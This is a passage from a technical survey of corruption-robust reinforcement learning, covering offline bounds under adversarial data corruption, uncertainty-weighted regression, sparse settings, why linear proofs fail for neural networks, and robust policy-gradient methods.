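with constant probability. This holds even if the adversary alters only rewards, and even if the experimenter may choose how to spread the data over the pairs. Once d reaches about 1/ε, no useful guarantee is possible.

This differs from robust statistics, where a mean can be estimated with an error that does not grow with the dimension. An RL dataset mixes many estimation problems, one for each pair, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. The factor of d also appears in the later online bound of order HdC from the previous section, although it first looked specific to offline learning because the best lower bound for online RL at the time lacked it.

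### Robust least-squares value iteration

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose is a version of value iteration with a regression method that tolerates false data. It splits the records at random into H parts, one for each step of the episode, and starts from the last step:

1. Compute the Bellman target of each record in the current part.
2. Fit the targets as a linear function of the features, using robust regression.
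3. Subtract the penalty, if there is one, and clip the result to the possible range.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. Use that result as the state's value when moving back one step.

The theorem holds for any regression method with the required error bound. Even ordinary least squares satisfies this bound if rewards lie in a known range. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same regression guarantee for problems with several agents.

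With full coverage, the algorithm needs neither a penalty nor the value of ε. If the reward noise is bounded, its loss falls to order H³ε/ξ as the dataset grows. In the best case, where ξ is about 1/d, this is H³dε, which matches the lower bound except for the powers of H. If ε exceeds ξ, the guarantee gives no useful bound, because the adversary can falsify every record in the worst-covered direction.

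With single-policy coverage, the remainder is of order H²d√(κε). As in the Q-learning bounds of the previous section, the dependence is on √ε, which is much larger than ε when corruption is rare.

The square root comes from the penalty. In a table, a penalty of about Hε/ν would be enough for a pair with a share ν of the data. This is the C/N bonus from the previous section, with shares instead of counts. But in linear problems where some direction has little data, the corresponding penalty becomes far larger than any error the adversary could cause. Zhang and colleagues instead use a penalty that equals H√(ε/ν) in a table. They compared the two in a simulation with three features, a million samples and 1% corruption. The older penalty was tighter under good coverage but grew rapidly as coverage worsened, while the new one stayed bounded. Neither was tight throughout, so they expect that replacing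 √ε with ε will require a third penalty.

### Why the agent has to know ε

The new penalty contains ε, so someone has to supply it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no cleverer algorithm can avoid this when coverage is partial. Consider a dataset of 10,000 records with two actions and rewards of 0 or 1. Action A appears 500 times and always paid 1. Action B appears 9,500 times and paid 1 half of the time. The adversary has altered either 5% of the records or none:

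- If the data are clean, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5.
- If the adversary has altered 500 records, A may be worth 0, with every one of its rewards false. B is still worth 0.5.

An algorithm that finds the best action when given enough clean data has to choose A here. In the corrupted case, it then loses 0.5. A larger dataset with the same proportions would not help. The theorem covers every ε up to 1/2 and gives a loss of at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/4. (The probability is not 1 because chance may put more records of A in the dataset than the adversary can alter.)

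An agent that knows ε is 5% can choose B. This is a bad choice if A really is worth 1, but the guarantee for single-policy coverage allows it. A makes up a twentieth of the data, so if A is the best action, κ is 20 and √(κε) is 1, which is too large to be a useful bound. If B is the best action, κ is about 1.05 and √(κε) is about 0.23. The guarantee for full coverage, which does not require knowing ε, is not useful here because ξ is also 5%.

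The same trick fails online, where the agent can choose to try A in, say, 5,000 of 10,000 episodes. An adversary limited to 5% of the episodes can falsify at most 500 of these trials, so A's average observed reward would be at most 0.1 if its true reward is always 0, and at least 0.9 if it is always 1. The agent can tell these cases apart without knowing ε. This is why the algorithm of Wei and colleagues in the previous section doesn't need to know the corruption level. The policy-gradient method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need to know it either, if it is given a policy that explores well enough.

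### How false records widen the confidence radius

In their 2023 paper on offline data, Ye and colleagues use the cumulative corruption ζ instead of ε and allow nonlinear Q-functions. They take uncertainty weighting from online RL. The weighting is easiest to understand in single-step episodes, where learning a Q-function is ordinary regression.

Record i has a state–action pair zᵢ and an observed reward yᵢ = f\*(zᵢ) + cᵢ + eᵢ. Here f\* is the true reward function, eᵢ is random noise and cᵢ is the corruption, whose absolute values add up to ζ. Least squares picks the function f̂ that minimises the sum of (f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)². Let gᵢ = f̂(zᵢ) − f\*(zᵢ) be its error at record i. Rearranging the squares gives

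Σ gᵢ² = [Σ (f̂(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² − Σ (f\*(zᵢ) − yᵢ)²] + 2 Σ gᵢeᵢ + 2 Σ gᵢcᵢ

The bracket is at most 0, because f̂ fits the observed rewards at least as well as f\* does. The noise term is at most of order ln N, where N again measures the size of the function class, since positive and negative noise largely cancel. Corruption need not cancel. All function values lie between 0 and 1, so no gᵢ is larger than 1, and the last term can be as large as 2ζ. The confidence radius, which is the square root of the whole sum, is therefore of order

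√(ζ + ln N)

The pessimistic penalty is this radius multiplied by the uncertainty at the given state-action pair. In a linear problem with n records and good coverage, that uncertainty is about √(d/n), so corruption adds about √(dζ/n) to the penalty. For d = 4, n = 1,000,000 and ζ = 10,000, this is 0.2.

### How the weights shrink it

The bound of 2ζ is so large because it allows the adversary to put all the corruption where f̂ is most wrong. These are likely to be isolated records, since nothing else in the data holds the fit in place there. Uncertainty weighting divides the squared error at each record by

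σᵢ² = max(1, Uᵢ/α)

where α is a number the user chooses and Uᵢ is the uncertainty of the record:

Uᵢ = max |f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ)| / √(λ + Σⱼ (f(zⱼ) − f′(zⱼ))²/σⱼ²)

The maximum is over all pairs of functions f and f′ in the class, and λ is a fixed positive number. Uᵢ is large if two functions can nearly agree on the whole dataset and still disagree at zᵢ. In a linear problem, 1/Uᵢ² is roughly the number of records that point in the same direction as record i. A record with 100 others like it has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and one with only four others has about 0.5. With α = 0.1, the first keeps its full weight and the second keeps a fifth of its weight.

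Now let L be the weighted squared error, Σ gᵢ²/σᵢ². The bound on the corruption term takes three steps:

1. Both f̂ and f\* belong to the class, so the definition of Uᵢ implies |gᵢ| ≤ Uᵢ√(λ + L).
2. The weights satisfy σᵢ² ≥ Uᵢ/α. Dividing by σᵢ² therefore gives |gᵢ|/σᵢ² ≤ α√(λ + L) for every record, however isolated.
3. The corruption term is now 2 Σ gᵢcᵢ/σᵢ², which is at most 2αζ√(λ + L).

The error L appears on both sides, since L is at most of order ln N + αζ√L. Solving for √L gives a confidence radius of order

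αζ + √(ln N)

If α is proportional to 1/ζ, the radius no longer grows with ζ. But a smaller α also discounts more records, which increases the agent's uncertainty everywhere and therefore the penalty. With this choice of α, the performance loss from corruption is about dζ/n instead of √(dζ/n), or 0.04 instead of 0.2 in the example.

Each weight depends on all the others, so an offline agent, which has the whole dataset at once, can't set them one at a time as an online agent does when data arrive. Ye and colleagues instead start with every σᵢ² at 1 and repeatedly recompute them all. The values converge because they can only rise and have an upper limit. The procedure stops when no value more than doubles in a round, and the proof holds despite the remaining inaccuracy.

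### The bound and when corruption takes over

The full algorithm, CR-PEVI, runs pessimistic value iteration with these weights at each of the H steps. For n episodes with a total reward between 0 and 1, its suboptimality is at most of order

H√(K ln N / n) + ζK/n

where K measures how uncertain the data leave the pairs that the best policy visits. In a linear MDP with good coverage in every direction, K is about d and ln N is about d², which gives

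Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n

Ye and colleagues also adapt the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues to show that no algorithm can do better than order dζ/n, even if it knows ζ.

The corruption term is larger than the statistical term when ζ exceeds H√(dn). With d = 4, H = 10 and a million episodes, both terms equal 0.08 at ζ = 20,000, which is 0.2% of the maximum possible corruption, nH. The table covers other amounts of data, leaving out constants and logarithms.

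| Episodes | Statistical term | Corruption term if ζ stays at 20,000 | Corruption term if ζ stays at 0.2% of nH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 8 (trivial) | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |

As in online learning, more data do not help against a fixed share of corruption.

Ye and colleagues improve on Zhang and colleagues by less than the step from √ε to ε suggests. Their bound is linear in ε only under full coverage, where Zhang and colleagues already had a loss proportional to ε. With single-policy coverage alone, K depends on the weights and therefore on the corruption level. Ye and colleagues remove this dependence by assuming that the dataset is sufficient to distinguish any two functions in the class. Their theorem does go further by accounting for the size of alterations, covering nonlinear functions and letting the adversary interfere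 during data collection. It also assumes Bellman completeness, which is hard to ensure for a neural network.

The user must supply ζ, as expected from the impossibility result. In experiments with a neural version of the algorithm, Ye and colleagues tune α instead. They also suggest setting α to about 1/√n, because in online RL this keeps the loss at the same order as with clean data as long as ζ is at most about √n.

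### When there are more features than samples

The factor d^(3/2) quickly makes the bound useless as d grows. With 100 features and H = 10, the statistical term falls below 1 only after 100 million episodes, even if the data are clean. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) study problems where d exceeds the number of samples, which makes all the earlier offline bounds vacuous. They assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but the agent does not know which. The adversary may alter a fraction ε of the trajectories.

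With full coverage, the earlier method still works if the regression is also sparse. The corruption term is then of order H³s√ε/ξ, with no power of d. This assumes that each feature, rather than the whole feature vector, is at most 1 in size, so ξ need not shrink as d grows. For example, ξ is 1 if the features are random signs. Under the same scaling, Zhang and colleagues' bound becomes about √d·ε/ξ, leaving out H. The sparse bound is smaller only if ε is above s²/d, which is 0.25% for s = 5 and d = 10,000. Below that, the older bound is better, provided there are enough samples for it to apply.

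With single-policy coverage, the usual proof fails even for clean data. The penalty must be at least as large as the error at every state–action pair. That error involves at most 2s features, but which ones are unknown, so the penalty must allow for the worst set of 2s features at each pair. Suppose s is 5 and each of 10,000 features is set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. Any fixed set of ten features contains five ones on average, but nearly every pair has at least ten ones among its 10,000 features, so the penalty has to allow for ten ones almost everywhere. This excess penalty is inversely proportional to coverage, so it is largest where data are scarce, and Tran and colleagues argue that it can make the guarantee vacuous. This failure of the proof method does not show that every algorithm of this type performs badly.

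Tran and colleagues solve this with an actor-critic algorithm, which fixes a policy (the actor) and then estimates its value (the critic). Value iteration instead computes a Q-function first and then picks the actions that score highest. This favours any state-action pair that the Q-function overrates, so the Q-function must not overrate any pair. In the actor-critic algorithm, only the estimate of the policy's value at the start of the episode has to be pessimistic. The critic finds the sparse Q-function that makes this value lowest while fitting the data. The actor then shifts probability towards actions with high Q-values, and the cycle repeats.

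The resulting corruption term is of order H³√(κsε). With s = 5, κ = 2 and ε = 0.1%, the square root is 0.1. With 10,000 features in place of s, it would be about 4.5. This is consistent with the lower bound of order dHε, because in the worst case behind that bound each state-action pair has its own feature. Some feature then appears in at most 1/d of the data, so the guarantee still depends on d through κ or ξ.

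The guarantee is still far from practical use. In this example, the factor H³ makes it trivial even when episodes last only four steps. The statistical term shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. The regression method behind the √ε rate also takes too long to compute. A faster method gives H³√(κs)·ε^¼, which raises the 0.1 in the example to 0.56. Even with the faster method, the critic has to search over sparse Q-functions, and Tran and colleagues know of no way to do this in polynomial time without further assumptions about the data.

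## Which steps of the proofs fail for neural networks?

Most of the guarantees for linear agents, online and offline, follow the same four steps:

1. Fit the Bellman targets by least squares within a chosen class of functions.
2. Bound the distance between the fit and the exact target, which gives a confidence set.
3. Add up the remaining uncertainty over the states and actions that matter. Online proofs do this with the eluder dimension, and offline proofs do it with coverage.
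4. Pass the errors back through the Bellman equation to bound regret or suboptimality.

The structure of a linear MDP makes every step of the proofs work. Each step can fail for a neural network, and in some cases theorems rule out any other proof from the same assumptions.

### Bellman targets outside the class

The first step assumes that the function class contains the true Q-function (realizability) and the exact Bellman target of every function in the class (Bellman completeness). Realizability alone is not enough because the agent regresses on targets built from its latest estimate, which could be any function in the class, rather than on the true Q-function.

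In a linear MDP, completeness holds automatically because the Bellman target of any function is linear in the features. In their offline paper, Ye and colleagues rely on this property, which is stronger than completeness. Their function class at each step must contain the Bellman target of every function with values between 0 and 1, including functions outside the class.

A bigger function class may violate completeness more than a smaller one, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. In supervised learning, by contrast, a class that is too small can be fixed by making it bigger. Suppose there are two states, X and Y, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. X always leads to Y, Y always leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0.

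A class containing only the zero function is complete, since the Bellman target of the zero function is also zero. Adding a function that gives X a value of 1 and Y a value of 2 makes the class incomplete, even though it still contains the true answer. The new function's target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in both states, and neither function in the class has those values. If the class grows to include every possible pair of values, as a table does, it is complete again.

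A wider network might be closer to completeness than a narrow one, or further away. It is hard to find out which, because the exact targets depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Jiang and Xie describe a way to build a complete class when the true environment belongs to a known list. Their method starts with any class, adds the Bellman targets of its functions under every environment on the list, and repeats this about as many times as there are steps in an episode. The resulting class is only moderately larger, but a standard network architecture would not happen to represent it.

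Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that realizability alone is not enough in general for any algorithm, even with good coverage. Their construction has two actions and a class of only two candidate functions, which contains the Q-function of every policy. No state–action pair is more than 16 times as common under any policy, at any step, as it is in the data. Choosing between two candidates would take a handful of samples in supervised learning, but here every algorithm that uses fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, falls short of the optimal return on some problem by a constant fraction of the maximum return. If the states were black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, S would be about 10³⁰ and the bound would be on the order of 10¹⁰ samples.

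The difficulty arises because the dataset mixes reachable states with states that no policy can reach, and the agent can't tell them apart because it rarely sees the same state twice. Real logs come from actual policies, so they contain only reachable states. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues covers such data, but it is weaker. The required number of samples is the smallest of three quantities, one of which is 2^(C/32), where C is the coverage ratio, which was 16 in the first theorem. This quantity is only 4 at C = 64 and doesn't reach a million until C = 640, so the theorem doesn't rule out efficient learning from logs with good coverage.

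### Small approximation errors and corruption

A large network may at least come close to representing the Q-function. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether close is good enough. They suppose that a linear function of d given features predicts the Q-function of every policy to within δ everywhere. Even so, some problems require a number of trajectories on the order of

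min(S, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16))

to find a policy within 1/2 of the best, when the maximum return is 1.

The hard problem is a binary tree with H levels, in which one state at the bottom gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. Each state's features are a random unit vector. In high dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is close to 0. If the weights at each level are the feature vector of the state on the path to the reward, the linear prediction is about 1 for that state and within δ of 0 for all others. The features therefore support an accurate linear Q-function, but they don't indicate where the reward is, so the agent has to search the tree even if it knows all the transitions in advance. If the linear prediction were exact, a polynomial number of trajectories would be enough in a deterministic environment like this one.

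Du and colleagues note that the result extends to neural networks, since linear functions are a special case, and that the last layer of a modern network often has many features. However, the bound is large only when the number of features, d, is very large. With H = 20 and δ = 0.1, it reaches a million trajectories when d is about 22,000, but with 1,000 features it is about 2, which is too small to be a meaningful limit. The bound is stronger for networks that represent the policy directly. Even when the best policy is exactly linear in the features, with a clear margin between actions, the agent may need about min(2^H, 2^d) trajectories.

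Approximation error also leaves less protection against corruption. In the regression of the previous section, each observed target was the true function plus noise plus corruption cᵢ. If the class doesn't contain the true function, we can replace it with the best function in the class plus the difference between the two. This difference enters the proof exactly where cᵢ did, so Ye and colleagues treat this error, called misspecification, as a special case of corruption.

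Suppose a function class misses the exact targets by 0.01 at every step of every episode. Over n episodes of H steps, these errors add up to ζ = 0.01nH, as much as if an adversary had corrupted 1% of the data. The corruption term in the bound of Ye and colleagues, dζ/n, then equals 0.01dH. With d = 4 and H = 10, this is 0.4 on a scale where the maximum return is 1, even though the data are uncorrupted. As with any fixed share of corruption, more data do not reduce this term. If an adversary does interfere, its corruption adds to ζ, and a poor fit alone is not enough to distinguish the two sources of error.

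### The eluder dimension of a single neuron

In online proofs, the third step needs a low eluder dimension, which limits how often new data can surprise the agent. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, make the informal definition given earlier exact, at a scale τ. Let f\* be the true function. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, … and functions f₁, f₂, … from the class such that, for every i,

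|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f\*(xᵢ)| > τ and Σⱼ﹤ᵢ (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f\*(xⱼ))² ≤ τ²

More exactly, the eluder dimension is the largest such length over all scales of at least τ and all choices of f\*. For a linear function passed through a curve, it is still roughly proportional to the number of features, as long as the curve's slope stays above some positive number.

The ReLU, the most common unit in neural networks, does not meet that condition because its output, max(0, w · x), is flat wherever w · x is negative. One can choose the weights so that the unit outputs 0 except in a small region. If the true function is 0, seeing zeros outside this region does not rule the unit out. In high dimensions there is room for exponentially many such regions, and each can produce one more observation that the earlier data did not predict.

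Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU unit is at least (R/4τ)^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs and R is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. With d = 20, R = 1 and τ = 0.05, this gives 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at about the same time, independently proves an exponential lower bound for ReLU networks. The online bound of Ye, Xiong and colleagues includes the total corruption ζ multiplied by the eluder dimension, so in this example ζ = 1 would already make the bound trivial for a run of a million episodes.

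This result means that a proof has to use some property of the trained network, because the class as a whole allows almost any behavior. It does not prove that networks are hard to train. Li and colleagues mention that guarantees based on the eluder dimension can be far too loose, and ordinary training may never produce a unit that is active on only one input.

Uncertainty weighting has the same problem offline, because it compares all pairs of functions in the class. If a unit can be active at one record and 0 at all the others, two functions can disagree at that record and agree on the rest of the dataset, so the record looks completely isolated. When this is true of every record, they all get the same weight, and the weighted regression becomes ordinary least squares. Neural versions of the algorithm therefore have to estimate uncertainty another way.

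### Features learned from false records

The linear theorems assume that the features φ, which determine which situations the agent treats as similar, are fixed in advance. An adversary can therefore alter the rewards and next states but not the features. A deep agent learns its features from the corrupted data, so the adversary can also influence them.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up round objects and 0 for all others. Its dataset has 1,000 records. In 475 the object is round and red, in 475 it is neither round nor red, in 25 it is only round and in 25 it is only red. An adversary flips the reward in the 50 records where the object is only round or only red. Colour now predicts the reward correctly in all 1,000 records, and shape in only 950.

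A linear agent that has both features will also learn that colour is what counts, but its uncertainty will remain high for an object that is red but not round. The standard uncertainty formula for linear regression gives that object only about 49 effective records, because so few records separate the two features. A network trained on the false rewards may keep only colour in its last layer. Using colour alone, the same object has 500 records, and a pessimistic penalty would be about a third as large. In that case, the corruption makes the estimate wrong and also makes the agent more confident in it.

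Jiang and Xie explain that if the true features are unknown but belong to a known set of candidates, the class of all linear functions of any candidate is still complete. This repairs the first step of the proof, but false records can still influence which candidate the agent picks.

### Gradient descent on moving targets

The first step in the previous section's bound on the confidence radius requires the fitted function f̂ to match the observed data at least as well as the true function f\* does. This holds by definition if f̂ minimises the squared error, but gradient descent on a network may not find the minimum. Any excess squared error adds directly to the square of the radius.

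Large networks often have the opposite problem, because they can fit every record exactly, including the false ones. The error at record i is then cᵢ + eᵢ, the full corruption plus the noise. Least squares in a small class limits the effect of corruption by making many records share a few weights, but a network that memorises its data loses this benefit.

Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty, since the targets change whenever the network does. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly computes Bellman targets for a fixed policy and fits a function to them. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this procedure can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a function class that has a single weight and contains the true Q-function.

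The states X and Y from above are enough to show this. Suppose the class has one weight w and gives X the value w and Y the value 2w. The true values are both 0, so the correct weight is w = 0. For any other w, the target in both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The class can't represent two equal values other than 0, so least squares can't fit both targets exactly. If the two states are equally common in the data, the new weight is 1.08w. After 100 rounds, the error is 2,200 times as large as at the start.

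Taking small gradient steps instead of solving each regression only slows the divergence, because the average step at any w still pushes w further from 0. Computing targets from an older copy of the network doesn't prevent divergence either. If the network has time to fit the old targets, w still grows by 8% each time the copy is updated.

The iteration diverges when X makes up more than a third of the records. At 30%, w shrinks by about 1% per round. If an adversary replaces a tenth of the dataset, all accurate records of Y, with accurate records of X, the share of X rises to 40% and w grows by about 3% per round. Every record is still accurate, so the cumulative corruption ζ, which counts only changes to Bellman targets, is 0. Bounds in terms of ζ can't cover this attack without completeness, which this function class lacks.

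The deadly triad is the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and data from another policy. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) addresses the third element by reweighting the data towards the states that the evaluated policy visits. In the example, the policy spends nearly all its time in Y. Giving Y nine tenths of the weight makes w shrink by about 8% per round, even though the function class is still incomplete. But an agent normally must estimate such weights from the same data, so false records could distort them.

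Another approach avoids the moving targets by directly minimising the gap between a function and its own Bellman target. The obvious estimate of this gap, the squared error, is biased, as Jiang and Xie explain. With only one observed next state per record, it includes the random variation of the target, which depends on the function being fitted. Minimising the squared error therefore favours functions that give all possible next states similar values, even when their true values differ. One can subtract an estimate of the variation, but this again requires completeness, meaning a second class of functions that contains all the Bellman targets.

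Recent work has reduced the need for completeness in narrower tasks. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives guarantees for correcting value estimates without assuming completeness. Its refinement that uses Monte Carlo returns (the rewards actually observed) does not need completeness either, but the bound for its bootstrapped refinement still contains a term for Bellman targets that fall outside the function class.

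None of this describes how a network trained by gradient descent reacts to false data. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists among the questions with no known prior work whether a theory of training could predict if a network will recover or diverge after its data are corrupted. It also raises the question of how to extend such a theory to reinforcement learning, where the data change with the policy.

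### Coverage that nobody can measure

The last step turns errors in the Bellman targets into errors in value. For tables, the contraction argument does this with the largest error over all states. Regression only controls the average error over the data, so the proof needs a way to get from the average under the data to the average under a policy. Jiang and Xie use the identity

estimated value − true value = (1/(1−γ)) · average of (f − Bellman target of f)

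where the average is over the states and actions that the policy visits, with later visits discounted. If no pair is more than C times as common under the policy as in the data, the root-mean-square error under the policy is at most √C times that under the data.

Suppose the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.01. A policy that spends all its time on a pair that makes up one record in 10,000 has C = 10,000, so its error there can be as large as 1. With γ = 0.9, its estimated value can be off by 10. An adversary can produce such an error by altering only that one record in 10,000.

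In a linear MDP, an agent can look for directions of the feature space with little data. But for general functions, Jiang and Xie note that C is usually inaccessible, because it depends on which states the policy would visit, and so on the unknown transitions. We also cannot assume that C is moderate. In a tree with A actions and H steps, where each path is a separate policy, some policy has C of at least A^H, whatever the data. With two actions and 50 steps, that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value by reweighting whole recorded episodes, needs no Q-function and no completeness. But its weights can also reach 2⁵⁰ in this tree if the behaviour policy chose its actions at random.

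Pessimism is supposed to work when the data cover only one good policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, found that this coverage is not enough, even if the function class is also realizable and complete. In their counterexample, the agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to a final state A and the other to a final state B, each through one of many intermediate states. Both A and B are worth 1 if the agent takes the right action there. The data show the right action in B but not in A, so the agent should go to B.

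The agent has to find out which first action leads there. It could do so from two records that share an intermediate state, one showing which first action led to that state and the other showing whether the state leads to A or B. When there are many intermediate states, the agent is unlikely to see such a pair. The only other clue is that the action leading to B gives a slightly higher average reward, by Δ. The agent therefore needs at least on the order of min(√S, 1/Δ²) records. For S = 10¹² states and Δ = 0.001, this is a million records, although the class contains only four functions.

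The agent in this example can narrow down the true Q-function very well and still be unable to determine which policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore split the suboptimality into an estimation error and a term for the difficulty of the decision. They list conditions that keep the second term small, such as a clear gap between the best action and the rest, or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Their analysis gives the first guarantee beyond the tabular case for Conservative Q-Learning, a popular deep offline algorithm that lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data. The guarantee assumes clean data, and for this algorithm it still relies on completeness.

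### Why deep agents often learn anyway

Deep RL works more often than it would if these worst cases were typical. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for the property that makes real benchmarks easier. They built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments, with 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on MiniGrid mazes. They used a program to list every state and transition in each environment, sometimes tens of millions of them, so that they could compute the theoretical bounds exactly. They then trained two standard deep agents on each environment for five million steps: DQN, the original deep Q-learning agent, and PPO, which improves a policy network directly.

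In about two thirds of the environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it acted at random from then on. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved, but only 24 of the 60 it did not solve.

The effective horizon generalises this property. It is defined using an agent that tries every sequence of k actions m times, each time following the sequence with random actions until the episode ends. The agent then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next step. With A actions, the effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) at which this agent finds the best policy at least half of the time. The agent needs H² · A^(effective horizon) steps, where H is the episode length.

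In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million. The table shows how well different bounds predicted PPO's results across BRIDGE.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with steps needed | Typical factor by which it was off | Accuracy in predicting success |
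|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| Bound for optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Bound that ignores rewards beyond a planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| Steps that DQN needed | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

For DQN, the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.74 and also an accuracy of 86%. These accuracies use the best cutoff for each bound, chosen after seeing the results. They are also less impressive for DQN, which solved 117 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time. Still, the effective horizon ranks environments by difficulty for one deep agent about as well as the other agent's results do. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out generalisation between similar states and is hard to compute without a full table of the environment.

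A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), adds neural networks and randomness. It makes the BRIDGE environments random by replacing each action with the previous one with 25% probability. Its algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random, fits a network to the observed returns, and then trains on Bellman targets for at most a few rounds. SQIRL reached an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none where both failed.

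SQIRL avoids several of the failures above. It has no exploration bonus, so its guarantee does not involve the eluder dimension. It uses few Bellman targets, or none when the random policy's Q-function is good enough, so errors have little chance to grow. The theorem requires only that the regression method predicts well on new data from the same distribution as its training data, which neural networks usually do in practice.

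The theorem does not cover corrupted data, however, because they no longer come from the right distribution. An environment that is easy to learn from clean data may therefore be fragile. In the version for random environments, the effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is now the smallest gap between the best action and the next best, and returns lie between 0 and 1. With three actions, k = 1 and an effective horizon of 10, Δ is about 0.007. Suppose this smallest gap occurs in the first state, where random exploration tries each action in a third of all episodes. An adversary can then close the gap by changing the returns of 0.24% of the episodes by 1 each.

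## What happens when provably robust algorithms are rebuilt with neural networks?

Some papers prove that an algorithm is robust in a linear or otherwise restricted setting, then test a neural version on simulated robots. Two examples are the policy gradient paper by Zhang and colleagues and the 2023 paper on offline reinforcement learning by Ye and colleagues. Both neural versions did much better on corrupted data than the standard methods they were based on. However, the code differs in several ways from the algorithm in the theorem, and at the tested corruption levels the bounds are so loose that almost any result would satisfy them.

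### Why policy gradients tolerate bounded corruption

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function. Zhang and colleagues analyse one called natural policy gradient. Its policy takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(s, a)), where φ is a list of known features and θ holds the weights to be learned. Each iteration has three steps:

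1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy. Each episode supplies one state–action pair and an estimate of the total reward that follows it.
2. Fit these totals by least squares as a linear function w · φ(s, a), where the length of w may not exceed a limit W.
3. Add a small multiple of w to θ. This makes actions with high fitted values more likely.

Because the totals consist of observed rewards rather than Bellman targets, the method doesn't need Bellman completeness, and its errors cannot feed back into its targets. However, it needs every policy's Q-function to be linear in the features.

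If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, each false total can shift the fit by only a limited amount, and corrupting a fraction ε of the episodes adds an amount of order ε to the mean squared error. The loss in value depends on the square root of that error, so it grows with √ε. An adversary therefore gains nothing by concentrating its budget in a few iterations. With a budget of 1%, spreading the corruption evenly contributes √0.01 = 0.1 to the loss in every iteration, while completely corrupting 1% of the iterations contributes 1 to each of those, an average of only 0.01 across all iterations.

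With enough data, the gap to the best policy is at most of order

W √(|A|κε / (1−γ)³)

where |A| is the number of actions and κ measures how well the agent's starting states cover what the best policy visits. The number of features does not appear directly.

### How filtering handles rewards of any size

Least squares has no such protection if a false reward can be arbitrarily large. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces it with an existing method for robust regression, SEVER:

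1. Fit the regression to the current samples.
2. For each sample, compute the gradient of its squared error, which is the direction in which that sample pushes w.
3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most. Score each sample by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between 0 and the highest score, discard the samples above it and start again.

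The filter works because false samples can move the fit far only if they pull the average gradient in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. Suppose the honest gradients have a variance of 1 in some direction and 1% of the samples are false. If the false samples all lie 20 units from the mean, they shift the average by 0.2, but they also raise the variance to about 5, and the filter detects them. To avoid detection, they must lie within about 10 units of the mean, where they at most double the variance and shift the average by at most 0.1, which is √ε for ε = 0.01.

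A gradient error of order √ε leaves a squared error of order √ε in the fitted values, and taking the square root gives a gap of order ε^¼. The filter discards some uncorrupted samples, but Zhang and colleagues prove that on average it discards at least as many corrupted ones.

### The test on simulated robots

The neural version of FPG is a modified form of TRPO, a method closely related to natural policy gradient that limits how much the policy can change in one update. This neural version departs from the theorem in most respects.

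| | Theorem | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | Linear in known features | Neural networks for the policy and for state values |
| Actions | A small finite set | Continuous |
| Starting states | Cover what the best policy visits | The ordinary start of each task |
| Returns | Observed totals | Observed rewards combined with learned value estimates |
| Samples to filter | One per episode | Every time step |
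| Filtering stops | When the variance is low enough | After four rounds, each removing a fraction ε/2 of the data |
| Corruption rate ε | Not needed | Supplied by the user |

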